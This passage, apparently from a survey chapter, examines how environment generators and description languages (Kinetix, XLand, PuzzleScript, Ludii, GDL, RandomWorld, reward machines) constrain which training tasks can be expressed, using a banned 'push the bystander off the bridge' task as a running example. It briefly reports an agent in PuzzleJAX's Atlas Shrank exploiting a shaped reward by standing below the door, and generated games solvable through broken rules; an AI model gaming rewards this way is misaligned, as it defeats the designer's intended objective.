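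This design also limits the size of scenes. The processor has to do the same work whatever is in the scene, so the engine handles every pair of shapes at every step, whether or not they touch. The 16 shapes of a large scene form 120 pairs, and 32 shapes would form 496. Unused parts still take up space. In *Leave No Observation Behind*, the agent receives 2,722 numbers for every task, with zeros for the missing parts.

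The fixed reward excludes more than the size limit does. A designer can't reward an agent for keeping a ball in the air for ten seconds, because nothing in the reward measures time. The designer can rebuild some goals from physical parts, such as "press the lever, then reach the goal", which works if the lever lifts a gate that blocks the way. Matthews and colleagues note that Kinetix could run with other rewards, but a person would have to program them.

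The generator also can't control what information is hidden from the agent. In the main experiments the agent receives the position and speed of every shape, so no scene can require it to search for something or remember what it saw earlier. Kinetix can show the agent a picture instead, but this setting applies to the whole experiment, so the generator can't hide one object in one level.

The generator also cannot add new physical laws. It can make a surface slippery or a ball bouncy, but it cannot add magnetism or water. Xu and colleagues list rope and spring tension among the features Kinetix lacks. A chain of short polygons could imitate a rope, but the six-joint maximum would limit it to seven links.

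Accepting these losses lets the designer list everything a scene may contain. A checker can count the thrusters or confirm that every surface has at least a certain friction just by reading the numbers. The format also has no instruction for opening a file or a network connection.

### A banned task made from permitted parts

Suppose the designer has banned environments that reward pushing a bystander off the bridge. Kinetix has no part called "bystander" and no reward for pushing, but its random generator could still build such an environment. The bridge would be a fixed polygon, and the cart would be a polygon with two circles attached by motorised joints. A loose green box near the edge would represent the bystander, and a blue slab would lie on the floor below. The agent would control the cart and earn its point by pushing the box off the bridge onto the slab. Including the walls, the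 scene would use eight polygons, two circles and two joints, well within the limits for a large level.

The level would pass all the generator's checks because it has one green shape, one blue shape and a motor, and the box stays where it is if the cart does nothing. The curriculum selects levels only by difficulty, so it could then choose this one for more training.

The numbers don't show whether the box represents a bystander or rubble that needs clearing. The designer could exclude this scene by requiring the green shape to be part of a body with a motor or thruster, but that would also exclude every task in which the agent has to throw, roll or carry a loose green object to the goal. The rule would still allow a scene with a green cart, a blue shape at the far end of the bridge and an ordinary box blocking the way, where the agent can again earn its point by pushing the box over the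 edge.

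## Task grammars for goals and rules

Kinetix lets a generator rearrange a scene but not change what earns the agent a point. A task grammar lets the generator define the goal by writing a formal expression that describes success, while the engine still supplies the objects and the physics. Such grammars can produce an enormous number of tasks from a short vocabulary, and some also let the generator write rules for how objects change.

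### A small grammar in full

Suppose the bridge world has twelve objects: the robot, a bystander, six crates and four places. The grammar below lists the type of each object, the types each operation needs and the type of expression it produces.

```
robot, bystander                      : Body
crate1, crate2, ... crate6            : Crate
near_bank, bridge, far_bank, water    : Place
every Body and every Crate is also a Thing

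at(Thing, Place)        : Goal
holds(Body, Crate)      : Goal
stacked(Crate, Crate)   : Goal
near(Thing, Thing)      : Goal
sees(Body, Thing)       : Goal

not(Goal)               : Goal
and(Goal, Goal)         : Goal
or(Goal, Goal)          : Goal
```

The five operations in the middle are predicates, which are statements about objects that are true or false at a given moment. Their two arguments must be different objects. To build a task, the generator starts with `Goal` and keeps replacing types with expressions of that type until only names are left:

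1. `Goal`
2. `and(Goal, Goal)`
3. `and(at(Thing, Place), not(Goal))`
4. `and(at(Thing, Place), not(at(Thing, Place)))`
5. `and(at(crate1, far_bank), not(at(bystander, water)))`

The robot succeeds if crate 1 is on the far bank and the bystander is not in the water.

Suppose the generator writes `and(at(crate1, far_bank), holds(bridge, robot))`. The first half is a valid Goal, but the second is not, because `holds` takes a Body as its first argument and the bridge is a Place. Since `and` lacks a second Goal, the checker rejects the whole expression. It does this in one pass through the text, without running the world. A decoder can also enforce these types while a language model is writing.

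### Counting the goals

Without types, each predicate accepts any ordered pair of different objects. There are 12 × 11 = 132 such pairs, so five predicates give 660 atomic goals, meaning goals without "not", "and" or "or". Joining two different atomic goals with "and" gives 660 × 659 / 2 = 217,470 combinations, if order doesn't matter. The types reduce the number of both atomic goals and combinations.

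| | Without types | With types |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `at` | 132 | 8 × 4 = 32 |
| `holds` | 132 | 2 × 6 = 12 |
| `stacked` | 132 | 6 × 5 = 30 |
| `near` | 132 | 8 × 7 = 56 |
| `sees` | 132 | 2 × 7 = 14 |
| **Atomic goals** | **660** | **144** |
| **Pairs joined with "and"** | **217,470** | **10,296** |

The types keep 22% of the atomic goals but less than 5% of the pairs, because both halves of a pair have to be well typed.

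The grammar still allows infinitely many expressions, since "not", "and" and "or" can be nested indefinitely. A depth limit makes the number finite. Let N_k be the number of expressions with at most k layers of these three operations. Then N_0 = 144 and N_{k+1} = 144 + N_k², again ignoring order and requiring the two parts of "and" and "or" to differ. One layer gives 20,880 expressions, two give about 436 million, and three give about 1.9 × 10^17. Many of these are equivalent, because "near" works in both directions and two "nots" cancel out. The limit also excludes useful tasks. Each layer at most doubles the number of atomic goals an expression can contain, so a goal that requires all six crates on the far bank needs three layers.

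### Harmful goals with the right types

Types exclude meaningless combinations, such as a bridge that holds a robot or a crate that sees a person, but not contradictions, such as crate 1 being both in the water and not in the water. They also allow the goal `at(bystander, water)`, which rewards the robot for getting the bystander into the river. A depth limit doesn't exclude this goal either, because it has no nesting.

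The designer could change the types so that `at` no longer accepts the bystander. This removes the harmful goal, but it also removes `not(at(bystander, water))`, which protects the bystander. Banning only the combination of bystander and water isn't enough, because a goal could still require the bystander to be on neither the banks nor the bridge, which leaves only the water.

A better fix is to remove the bystander from the arguments `at` accepts and add the clause "and the bystander is not in the water" to every finished goal. The clause has to stay outside the rest of the expression, because putting it inside a "not" would reward harm again. No goal can then reward the robot while the bystander is in the water, but a goal such as `near(bystander, crate1)` can still reward it for moving the bystander somewhere else. The robot may also still have an incentive to push aside a bystander who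 is in its way, because that incentive comes from the layout of the world, which the goal's types don't describe.

### Goals in XLand

In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) used a much larger grammar of this kind for XLand, a simulated 3D world with up to three players. Objects come in three colours and four shapes, which makes twelve kinds. The predicates are near, on, see and hold, and they apply to objects, players and coloured floors. A goal consists of options joined with "or", and each option consists of predicates or their negations joined with "and". With about 200 atomic predicates, there are more than 10^18 goals with three options of three predicates each. There are more than 10^37 two-player games, which pair one goal with another.

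A player earns 1 point at every step in which its goal is true. Hide-and-seek needs only two short goals, `see(me, opponent)` for the seeker and `not(see(opponent, me))` for the hider. In a version of capture the flag, one player's goal is for the black cube to be on the blue floor and not on the red floor, and the other player's goal is the reverse.

Stooke and colleagues also calculate a game's competitiveness from its goals. They list every combination of true and false predicates, keep those in which at least one player earns a point, and find the share of these in which some players earn a point and others don't. If one player has to hold a yellow sphere and the other has to stand near a yellow pyramid, at least one player earns a point in three of the four combinations, and only one player does in two of those three. The game's competitiveness is therefore 2/3. Hide-and-seek has a competitiveness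 of 1.

Capping this number would be a poor way to exclude hostile games. The sphere player and the pyramid player have no obvious reason to interfere with each other. A game in which two robots both earn points when the same bystander is in the water would have a competitiveness of 0.

The trained agent earned some reward on every test task that people could solve, including forms of hide-and-seek and capture the flag that it had never played in training. Earning some reward is a low bar, but the range of tasks is notable. Stooke and colleagues found it particularly important to adjust the tasks to the agent's progress rather than draw them evenly from the whole space.

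### Rules that change from task to task

XLand's physics is the same in every task. A new goal changes which arrangements earn points, but it cannot make a new arrangement possible. No goal in the bridge grammar, for example, can make two crates combine into a ladder. This helps the designer, because one study of what the engine can do applies to every goal. The drawback is that the agent never has to work out how an unfamiliar world behaves.

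DeepMind's next version of XLand, described in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), added *production rules* to vary the dynamics as well. Each rule has a condition and a list of new objects. When the condition becomes true, the objects named in it disappear and the new ones appear. For example, a rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when the two are near each other. The system can hide all or part of a rule, so the agent has to experiment. This version has more than 10^40 possible tasks, and DeepMind used it to train the AdA agent.

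DeepMind did not release XLand, but *XLand-MiniGrid* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) is an open-source version on a flat grid, with 14 kinds of goal and 11 kinds of rule. Each goal or rule is encoded as a list of numbers, one for its kind and the rest for its arguments. In one task, the agent has to put a blue pyramid next to a purple square, which turns both into a red circle, and then put the red circle next to a green circle. If it puts the purple square next to a yellow circle instead, another rule makes the task unsolvable.

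The generator builds such tasks backwards. It picks a goal, then rules that produce the objects the goal needs, then rules that produce the objects those rules need, and so on. Only the objects needed by the last rules picked appear on the grid at the start. The generator also adds distractor rules, which use up needed objects without producing anything useful, so that the agent can't succeed by triggering every rule it finds.

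Each goal or rule needs at most two objects, so the number of rules can double with every level. The published sets of tasks differ mainly in how many levels they have.

| Set of tasks | Levels of rules | Most rules leading to the goal | Distractor rules | Most rules in total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trivial | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Small | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Medium | 2 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| High | 3 | 14 | 4 | 18 |

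The vocabulary also limits how deep a tree can be. Ten colours and seven shapes give 70 different objects, and the generator doesn't reuse an object within a tree. A goal with four full levels of rules needs 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62 objects. A fifth full level would need another 64, so longer chains are possible only if some branches stop early.

Nikulin and colleagues trained an agent with memory on each set and hid the goals and rules from it, so it had to infer them from experience. Its results were far from optimal, even after a trillion steps on the hardest set. The researchers also trained the agent on about 300,000 tasks whose goals all involved holding an object, standing next to one or putting two together, then tested it on other kinds of goals from the same grammar. It did much worse on these, even in the trivial set.

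Varying the rules exposes weaknesses that a fixed world can hide. *CODE-SHARP* (2026) tested several methods of acquiring skills on XLand-MiniGrid, with new rules drawn for each episode. OMNI, which follows fixed sequences of target states, did considerably worse than the other methods, because a sequence that works in one episode may fail in the next. One test required a red key that any of 18 possible rules might produce. The paper's agent, whose skills are reward programs, picked up the key in over 37% of episodes, compared with 7.5% for ELLM, a rival method. These results compare whole methods, so they don't isolate the effect of training under varied rules.

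XLand-MiniGrid is narrower than XLand in other ways. It can't join goals with "and" or "or", and each rule can produce only one object. A generator can combine the existing kinds of rule, but adding a new kind requires editing the engine's source code.

Production rules also create a new way for a task to reward harm. Suppose a rule in the bridge world turns the bystander into a key when the robot comes near, and the goal is to hold the key. The goal doesn't mention the bystander, so a checker has to trace the rules backwards to find the problem. The designer can prevent this with types that allow rules to use up a Crate but never a Body.

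### Games that people made up

Researchers chose the goals in XLand's grammar in advance. For *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (2024), Davidson, Todd and colleagues instead asked people to invent single-player games in a simulated child's bedroom. They translated 98 of these games by hand into a formal language and changed the language whenever a game contained something it couldn't express.

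Every program in this language describes the play in one section and the scoring in another. It can also specify how to prepare the room and when the game ends. A throw into a bin has three parts in sequence: the player holds the ball, the ball moves while nobody holds it, and the ball is in the bin. The language can therefore describe how something happens over time, while an XLand goal depends only on the current moment.

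The language has names for kinds of object, but its grammar doesn't enforce them, so a valid program can test whether a bin is inside a ball. To see how much the grammar achieves by itself, Davidson and colleagues drew 6,144,000 random programs from it, using the frequencies in the human games. They checked both the random programs and the human games for 21 basic properties, such as whether the program uses every variable it declares. All 98 human games passed, but only 11 of the random programs did, or about one in 560,000.

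They therefore trained a scoring function on 89 features of a program. It learned to score the human games higher than 100,352 damaged copies, in which a random but grammatical fragment replaced part of the original. They then used MAP-Elites to search for the highest-scoring program in each of 2,000 categories, defined by features such as how many kinds of throwing or stacking a game involved.

Two of the features captured physical common sense by checking recordings of people playing in the room. If a recording showed a ball in a bin, for example, the scoring function treated that combination as feasible. In 76% of the games from the full system, someone in the recordings had satisfied every component at least once. Without the two features, the figure was 29%. This comparison favours the full system, since the same recordings supplied both the features and the test. The features can also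 count against a feasible game that nobody tried.

A hundred people then rated human-made and generated games without knowing which was which. Generated games from the same categories as human-made ones did not differ significantly from them on any of seven measures, including fun, creativity and human likeness. Generated games from categories without human examples were harder to understand, less fun and less human-like. The raters didn't agree closely with each other, and they saw only about 30 games from the 1,953 categories without human examples.

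These results suggest that a designer could combine types with a learned score. Types could rule out the bin inside the ball, but not a game that ends after five throws and awards points only for blocks on the desk. A learned score can mark such a game down but, unlike a type rule, can't guarantee that it is excluded. The score also favours typical games, and the raters found higher-scoring games less creative.

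### Tasks that unfold in stages

A goal that checks only the current state can reward the wrong behaviour. The valid goal derived earlier rewards the robot if crate 1 is on the far bank and the bystander is not in the water. It would do so even if the robot had knocked the bystander in and the bystander had since climbed out.

A *reward machine* can record the fall. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines one as a finite set of stages, a starting stage, a set of final stages, a function that picks the next stage from the events that have just occurred, and a function that sets the reward. In the paper's example, an agent has to fetch coffee and take it to an office, and the task ends without reward if the agent steps on a decoration. The same structure works for the bridge example.

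| Current stage | Event | Next stage | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | The bystander is in the water | End | 0 |
| Start | The robot holds crate 1, and the bystander is not in the water | Carrying | 0 |
| Carrying | The bystander is in the water | End | 0 |
| Carrying | Crate 1 is on the far bank, and the bystander is not in the water | End | 1 |

In effect, a reward machine is a grammar for sequences of events, and the sequences that earn reward are its valid sentences. Because the number of stages is finite, a checker can follow every path through the table and confirm that none rewards the robot after a fall. Like any checker, it covers only the events the engine reports.

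A reward machine can reward the fifth delivery by using a separate stage for each delivery, but it can't keep an unlimited count because it has a finite number of stages. Davidson and colleagues use a similar machine to score their games, and *ARM-FM* (2025) uses foundation models to produce reward machines automatically.

### Typed tools

The same approach works for language models that learn to use software tools, such as a function that looks up a price. *Procedural Environment Generation for Tool-Use Agents* (Sullivan, Hartmann and Koller, 2025) presents RandomWorld, a system with 73 basic types. These types, which include month names, film titles, prices and hotel ratings, are much more specific than the usual "text" or "number". Some are subtypes of others. For example, an actor's name is also a person's name, so a tool that accepts any person's name will accept an actor's.

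Each type has a generator, which produces examples, and a recogniser, which tests whether a value belongs to the type. To create a tool, RandomWorld picks input and output types and prompts a language model for a plausible name and description. The model also rates the description's realism, and RandomWorld discards any tool rated below 4 out of 5. Only about 11% of proposed tools are kept. When an agent calls a tool, the recogniser checks the input and the generator supplies a random output. RandomWorld stores this output so that repeating the call returns the same result.

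RandomWorld builds a task by chaining tools whose types match. It starts with the types of information the user will provide, adds a tool that can accept them, and makes that tool's output available to later ones. It removes calls that don't contribute to the final answer and adds new ones until the chain reaches the chosen length, which was between two and eight calls in the experiments. A language model then writes an instruction for the chain. The system keeps the task only if a model can reach the right answer from that instruction. About 60% of environments passed this check.

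Sullivan and colleagues trained two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 12,000 of these environments. The models improved on a range of tool-use tests and set new records on two measures of NESTFUL, a test of chained calls. Generating the environments cost about $150 in language-model fees.

The types guarantee that a tool's output has the right form, but not that it is sensible. For example, a price is a random number between 1 and 5,000, whatever the product. The types also don't record what a task is for. Suppose one tool finds a person's address and another sends a parcel to an address. A chain of these two tools has the same types whether the instruction describes a birthday present or a threat, because the language model writes the instruction in prose, which the type system doesn't check.

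## Domain-specific languages for whole environments

A domain-specific language (DSL) for whole environments covers more than a task grammar, because the generator can use it to describe the objects, rules, layout and winning conditions in one short file. *PuzzleScript*, which the game designer Stephen Lavelle released in 2013, is one such language for puzzle games on a grid. In *PuzzleJAX*, Earle, Todd and colleagues (2025) collected over 26,000 saved or shared PuzzleScript files and reduced them to more than 8,000 separate games.

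### A river crossing in PuzzleScript

The bridge world can be written as a small PuzzleScript game if the player has to fill the river with a crate. The version below leaves out the section that gives each object a name and a picture.

```
LEGEND
. = Background     # = Wall      P = Player
C = Crate          W = Water     E = Exit

COLLISION LAYERS
Background
Exit
Player, Crate, Wall, Water

RULES
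[ > Player | Crate ] -> [ > Player | > Crate ]
[ > Crate | Water ]  -> [ | ]

WIN CONDITIONS
All Player on Exit

LEVELS
########
#P.CW.E#
########
```

The legend gives each object a character for drawing levels. Objects on the same collision layer can't share a square, so the player can't walk through walls or water. The exit has its own layer, which lets the player stand on it.

Each rule replaces the pattern on the left with the pattern on the right. The vertical bar separates neighbouring squares, and ">" marks an object that is trying to move along the pattern. The first rule makes a crate move when a player moves towards it. The second removes both the crate and the water when a crate moves towards water. The engine turns each rule into four versions, one for each direction.

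When someone presses an arrow key, the engine marks the player with that direction. It then goes through the rules in order, repeating each rule until the rule changes nothing. Finally, it moves every marked object one square, unless something is in the way, and checks the winning condition. Pressing the right arrow key five times solves the level.

| Key press | Effect of the rules | Row afterwards |
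| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | None | `#.PCW.E#` |
| 2 | The crate starts to move, then disappears with the water | `#..P..E#` |
| 3 | None | `#...P.E#` |
| 4 | None | `#....PE#` |
| 5 | None | The player is on the exit and wins |

### What the file can and can't express

The legend can also define a name that covers several objects. Suppose a generator adds a bystander, writes `Pushable = Crate or Bystander`, and uses `Pushable` in place of `Crate` in both rules. If a bystander replaces the crate in the level, the player wins by pushing the bystander into the river and walking across, although the winning condition is still `All Player on Exit`.

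A checker can catch this without running the game. It expands the names in the legend and looks for any rule that moves or removes a bystander, or that creates another object on the bystander's layer, because the new object could replace the bystander. The check would reject even a game in which the player pushes a bystander out of the path of a boulder. It would probably also reject *Kettle*, an existing PuzzleScript game in which the player moves lines of police officers to squeeze a crowd of civilians into a small square.

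The winning conditions offer little protection. Earle and colleagues list four forms: all of one object on another, some of one object on another, some of an object present, and none of an object present. A file can require several of these at once. Adding `Some Bystander` protects a lone bystander, but if there are two, the player can drown one and still win, since no form counts objects. The designer can prevent this with an earlier rule, `[ > Bystander | Water ] -> [ | Body ]`, and the condition `No Body`. The rules can store information on the board for the winning conditions to test. This helps the designer, but a generator can use the same method to build a goal that the four forms seemed to exclude.

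Other limits in PuzzleScript are firmer. Like Kinetix, it gives the generator no way to open files or network connections. It has no continuous movement and no second player who moves independently; a game can have several avatars, but one key press moves them all. It has no numerical variables, so a game has to keep any score as a row of tokens on the board. Because the board never grows and the file lists every kind of object, each level has finitely many states, and a checker can search a small level completely.

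### Choosing the basic elements

Languages for whole games differ mainly in how much their primitives already do.

| Language | Made for | Primitives | How a description defines change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PuzzleScript | Grid puzzles | Objects, directions, patterns of squares | Replace one local pattern with another |
| VGDL (Video Game Description Language) | Arcade games | Kinds of sprite and effects of collisions | Pick an effect for each pair of sprites that collide |
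| Ludii | Mostly board games, also card and dice games | Hundreds of game terms, such as board, piece, hop and slide | Combine ready-made kinds of move |
| GDL (Game Description Language) | General game-playing competitions | Logical facts and a few keywords | State which facts will hold next |

In VGDL, pushing a crate is a single ready-made effect. The generator can choose it for crates or for bystanders, but it can't define a new effect. Ludii's primitives are similarly high-level. *Ludii* (Piette, Soemers and colleagues, 2019) calls them *ludemes* and describes them as easily understandable game concepts. Tic-tac-toe takes a dozen lines, including `(end (if (is Line 3) (result Mover win)))`.

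GDL has no built-in board, piece or line. The author has to construct them from facts, such as which cell contains which mark, and rules that derive the next facts from the current ones. This makes GDL flexible but harder to inspect. Ludii's engine fixes the meaning of "hop", but a GDL author could give that name to any move.

Ludii generates its grammar automatically from its Java source code. *An Overview of the Ludii General Game System* (2019) therefore claims that Ludii can in theory support any rule programmable in Java. This flexibility is available to developers who add Java classes to the system. A generator that can only write game descriptions has to use the existing terms, so a designer who wants a fixed vocabulary should prevent the generator from changing the source code.

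### Versions for fast training

Reinforcement learning needs millions of steps, and engines made for human players are slow. Two newer systems compile game descriptions for graphics processors using JAX, a Python library for fast numerical computing. JAX requires every array to have a fixed size before the program starts, which limits what the game descriptions can express.

*Ludax* (Todd, Padula and colleagues, 2025) presents a language modelled on Ludii for two-player board games without hidden information. Players either place pieces or move them by stepping, hopping or sliding. A game's author can restrict these moves, add effects such as capturing, and combine conditions with logical operators. The compiler works out in advance whatever depends only on the board. For Connect Four, this includes the 69 possible lines of four on the six-by-seven board. The compiled game looks up these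 lines after each move, whereas Ludii would scan outwards from the last piece.

When Ludii also had to produce the fixed-size data that learning algorithms need, Ludax's speed ranged from about 3 times Ludii's on English draughts to about 450 times on Hex. Hand-written JAX versions of some games were faster still, but this made little difference in training, saving about 1.5% of the total time on Reversi. Todd and colleagues expect that Ludax will probably never match Ludii's generality. For example, it can't describe card games, and at publication it didn't support irregular boards.

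PuzzleJAX keeps the original PuzzleScript language and replaces the engine. Its new engines ran 2 to 16 times as fast as the original in the games tested. Earle and colleagues tested whether the new engines behave the same way by searching for solutions in the original engine and replaying them in the new ones. Most games passed. The JAX engine omits PuzzleScript's `rigid` keyword for simplicity, which caused most of the compilation errors. Games with random events caused many of the remaining mismatches. A designer who approves a game in one engine and trains agents on it in another needs a test like this.

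### Language models as authors

*ScriptDoctor*, by Earle, Khalifa and colleagues (2025), has a language model write complete PuzzleScript games. The model gets ten attempts. After each one, the system returns any compilation errors and the results of searching up to a million states in each level for a solution. An attempt succeeds if the game compiles and every level has a solution longer than ten moves.

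Putting human-made games in the prompt greatly improved GPT-4o's results. Over 20 trials per setting, 30% of its games compiled without examples in the prompt, and none of those had a level that took more than one move to solve. With examples, 70% compiled and 40% had such a level. Earle and colleagues point out that PuzzleScript is much rarer than Python, so a model needs to see examples to get the syntax right. They also compared three models, but newer ones have since overtaken all of them.

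| Model, with examples | Compiles | Some level takes more than 1 move | Every level takes more than 10 moves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 67% | 40% | 7% |
| o1 | 87% | 67% | 7% |
| o3-mini | 93% | 47% | 20% |

The samples are very small. The paper reports ten games per model, but its percentages fit fifteen better, which would make o3-mini's 20% three games.

A game can also pass every test and still not work as intended. In one of GPT-4o's games, a wizard can teleport through some walls and destroy others. The solver used the destruction rule to shift a second character into position, so that a final step brought both to their targets. Earle and colleagues found that the most complex games were often solvable in spite of broken rules, or even because of them. Selecting for complex solutions may therefore favour games whose rules have unintended effects. This is a concern for designers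 who want to exclude certain incentives.

*Grammar-Based Game Description Generation Using Large Language Models* (Tanaka and Simo-Serra, 2026) concentrates on getting the syntax right. The system turns an ordinary description of a game into a Ludii file in two stages. The model first builds a minimal grammar containing only the parts of the language that the game needs. It then writes the game and improves the draft step by step, using a parser that finds which parts are valid and which symbols could follow. This did significantly better than using the model's answers directly. Tanaka and Simo-Serra chose Ludii because its grammar covers complete games and it can model more games than VGDL. They report over 1,000 games for Ludii and 195 for VGDL.

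A minimal grammar could also restrict what a game contains. If it leaves out hopping, no game written in it can have a hopping piece. But in this system the language model selects the minimal grammar, to make its output more likely to be correct, so a designer who wanted to exclude hopping would have to remove it from the full grammar first.

### A language chosen for safety

*Real-Time World Crafting* (Drake and Dong, 2025) uses a DSL because running arbitrary code from a language model could crash or compromise a game. In the prototype, players describe magic spells or new materials in ordinary words, and a model translates the descriptions into structured data. A spell is a collection of ready-made components. For example, "A controllable wind pixie that warps me when I call" becomes a slow projectile with the element wind, a steering component and a button that teleports the player. A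 material is a nested list of conditions and actions, such as swapping places with the air below.

Before a script runs, a validator checks its syntax, component names and number ranges. It repairs small errors, for example by filling in a missing number with a default. If it can't repair the script, the spell fails harmlessly.

Drake and Dong tested four models with six kinds of prompt on 100 descriptions, half of them spells and half materials. Between 96% and 100% of the spell scripts were valid, depending on the model and prompt. For materials, where the order of the rules matters, the range was 76% to 100%, and nearly all the low scores came from prompts without examples. These figures include scripts that the validator repaired, so they don't show how often the models wrote valid scripts unaided.

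The automated tests also show little about safety under attack, because they used only good-faith requests. Drake and Dong acknowledge that a finished product would need stronger defences against hostile ones. The case for safety rests on the design, in which a script can't do anything to the computer that the components don't already do, provided the interpreter has no bugs. Inside the game, harmless components could still combine into a spell that ruins it for everyone else, and checking each number's range wouldn't prevent this.

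### Ten keywords for every finite game

A language with few keywords can still describe a wide range of environments. GDL-II, the extended version of GDL, has ten special keywords, and Thielscher proved in *The General Game Playing Description Language Is Universal* (2011) that they are enough to describe every finite *extensive-form game*. The extensive form is the standard mathematical way to represent a game as a tree, in which each point is a state, each branch is a move, and each end point gives every player a payoff. Some branches may depend on chance, and an *information set* groups the states that a player can't tell apart.

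The proof turns any such tree into a GDL file by naming every state and writing out every branch. In the earlier example, the robot earns 60 points if it waits for the bystander and 70 if it pushes the bystander off the bridge. A game with only this decision needs ten lines of GDL.

```
role(robot).
init(s0).
legal(robot, 1) <= true(s0).
legal(robot, 2) <= true(s0).
next(s1) <= true(s0), does(robot, 1).
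next(s2) <= true(s0), does(robot, 2).
terminal <= true(s1).
terminal <= true(s2).
goal(robot, 60) <= true(s1).
goal(robot, 70) <= true(s2).
```

Move 1 is waiting and move 2 is pushing, but the file contains neither word. Chance events take slightly more work to encode, because GDL-II's random player always chooses each of its moves with equal probability. If a bridge segment has a 40% chance of collapsing, the file gives the random player five moves, two of which lead to the state where the segment has collapsed. For hidden information, the robot receives only a number that identifies its information set.

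Ludii has a much stricter structure, with terms meant for board games and strong typing that forbids many combinations of them. *The Ludii Game Description Language is Universal* (Soemers, Piette and colleagues, 2022) proves that it too can represent any finite game tree. The proof represents the game tree as a board. A neutral piece, which no player can see, marks the true state and moves along the branches. Each player also has a private copy of the tree, with pieces on every state that the player considers possible.

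These languages are universal only in a limited sense. Both proofs cover only games that have finitely many states and always end, so continuous physics has to be approximated in steps. Thielscher mentions open-world games such as Scrabble, and physical games, as possible extensions. The proofs also guarantee only that the moves, chances, payoffs and information are preserved. An agent in the Ludii version sees pieces on a diagram, with no robot, bridge or bystander. Whether this still counts as the banned environment depends on what the designer is worried about. If the worry is that the agent will learn to push people it can see, the diagram is probably harmless.

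Such files also become very large. If we count each sequence of moves separately, tic-tac-toe has 549,946 states. The Ludii version in the proof would need three copies of the game tree, or about 1.65 million points on the board, and separate rules for each state. Thielscher notes that his files are about as large as the tree. A limit on file length therefore allows small games written this way, like the ten-line game above, but excludes nearly all large ones, so the generator has to describe those with general rules.

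The proofs mean that a DSL's lack of a word for some kind of environment is only weak evidence that the language can't express it. A DSL can still reliably prevent games from affecting the host computer, and it can make unwanted games long or awkward to write, so that a generator is less likely to produce them. To exclude an incentive completely, the designer has to change what the language can express about moves and payoffs, or check each game.

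### Recursion, size and reward

A checker can work out more of a description's behaviour from its text if the description cannot refer to itself. In Drake and Dong's game, a spell can trigger further spells, but each must be written out in full inside the first, so a checker can list every stage. If a spell could call itself by name, a two-line script could keep producing projectiles forever. Ludax fixes the number of repetitions in every loop at compile time. PuzzleScript is less strict, because it repeats rules until they have no effect. If one rule in a loop turns crates into barrels and the next turns barrels back into crates, the turn never ends unless the engine imposes a limit.

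The number of objects matters for the same reason. A fixed board keeps every PuzzleScript level finite, and GDL's syntax rules guarantee that each state contains finitely many facts. But GDL's rules don't limit how many different states a game can pass through. The rule `next(count(s(?n))) <= true(count(?n))` adds another "s" to a counter every turn, so the counter can grow without limit. The designer can make the number of states finite by limiting the number of turns, but this excludes longer games.

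Whether the generator can write the reward is the design choice that affects incentives most directly. A generator writing in GDL can assign any payoff to any final state. *A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments* (Liu and David, 2026) keeps the reward outside the generator's control. In its example, a fire engine crosses a forest of 16 tiles. It earns 10 points for reaching the goal and 1 for its first visit to water, and loses 1 for entering a fire and 0.1 for each tile of vegetation. The generator changes only the tiles. It undoes any change that moves the start, the goal or the water, and every forest must be solvable. If each of the other 13 tiles can be road, vegetation or fire, there are about 1.6 million layouts before the solvability check.

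In PuzzleJAX, the game file contains the winning condition, and a fixed formula outside the file rewards the agent for getting closer to meeting it. This stops a generator from setting arbitrary rewards, but the formula can reward the wrong behavior in games its designers didn't have in mind. In *Atlas Shrank*, the player has to build stairs out of boulders to reach a door. The agent earned reward by walking along the ground floor until it stood several levels below the door, and random exploration almost never got it out of there.

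### Specifying environments without engineers

*Environment Descriptions for Usability and Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (Soemers, Samothrakis and colleagues, 2024) argues that DSLs would make reinforcement learning usable by more people. Engineers usually write training environments in general-purpose languages, often with specialised code for graphics processors. This excludes small organisations whose staff know their problem well but can't program a simulator. With a suitable DSL, they could describe the problem themselves. A language model could also write the first draft from a plain-language description, and the user would only have to check and correct a short, readable file.

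The paper's best evidence that non-programmers can use a DSL is Ludii's library of over 1,200 games, some of them by game designers with little or no programming experience. The paper has no experiment comparing how well non-programmers do with a DSL and with other methods. A DSL also doesn't guarantee that they will do well, since Soemers and colleagues describe GDL, another DSL, as error-prone and demanding for authors.

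Drake and Dong's results suggest that ordinary language doesn't remove the difficulty either. They had a model describe 30 randomly generated spells in different styles, then had models rebuild the spells from those descriptions. Technical descriptions led to significantly more accurate copies than narrative ones. In a pilot study with six players, some also had trouble understanding what the system could do. Someone who doesn't know the components can't easily tell whether the model misunderstood a request or the domain-specific language couldn't express it.

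Engineers still have to build the language, its compiler and its checks. Drake and Dong say the kind of work changes, with developers having to design components that combine well instead of writing every spell. In Liu and David's method, a domain expert defines what a forest can contain, and a reinforcement learning expert still has to write the first environment and set up the changes and constraints.

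A language that is easy for people to use can be awkward for learning algorithms. Most deep-learning agents need a complete list of possible actions before training starts. Ludii's rule for Hex lets a player add a piece to any empty cell. A person can see that the number of possible moves equals the number of cells, but Soemers and colleagues know of no general way to work out the number of moves automatically for every Ludii game. Programs that connect Ludii to neural networks sometimes have to use the same output for several different moves, so the network can't tell those moves apart. Ludax avoids the problem because it supports so few kinds of move that it can derive the list of actions from them and the size of the board.

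## General-purpose code limited to an approved interface

A designer can let the model write Python, which it already writes well, and limit what the code can access, instead of building a domain-specific language. The program's interface to the engine is a set of functions that the designer has approved. This interface can be as wide as a whole physics simulator or as narrow as a dozen numbers and a few building commands.

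### Python for a whole physics simulator

Faldor and colleagues chose a wide interface for their system, OMNI-EPIC, letting the generator write almost everything except the physics and the robot. OMNI-EPIC writes Python for PyBullet, a general physics simulator often used for robots. After reading about similar tasks that earlier agents learned or failed to learn, a language model describes a new task in ordinary words. A language model then turns this description into a Python class, with separate functions to put everything in its starting position, move the world forward a step, calculate the reward and decide whether the attempt is over.

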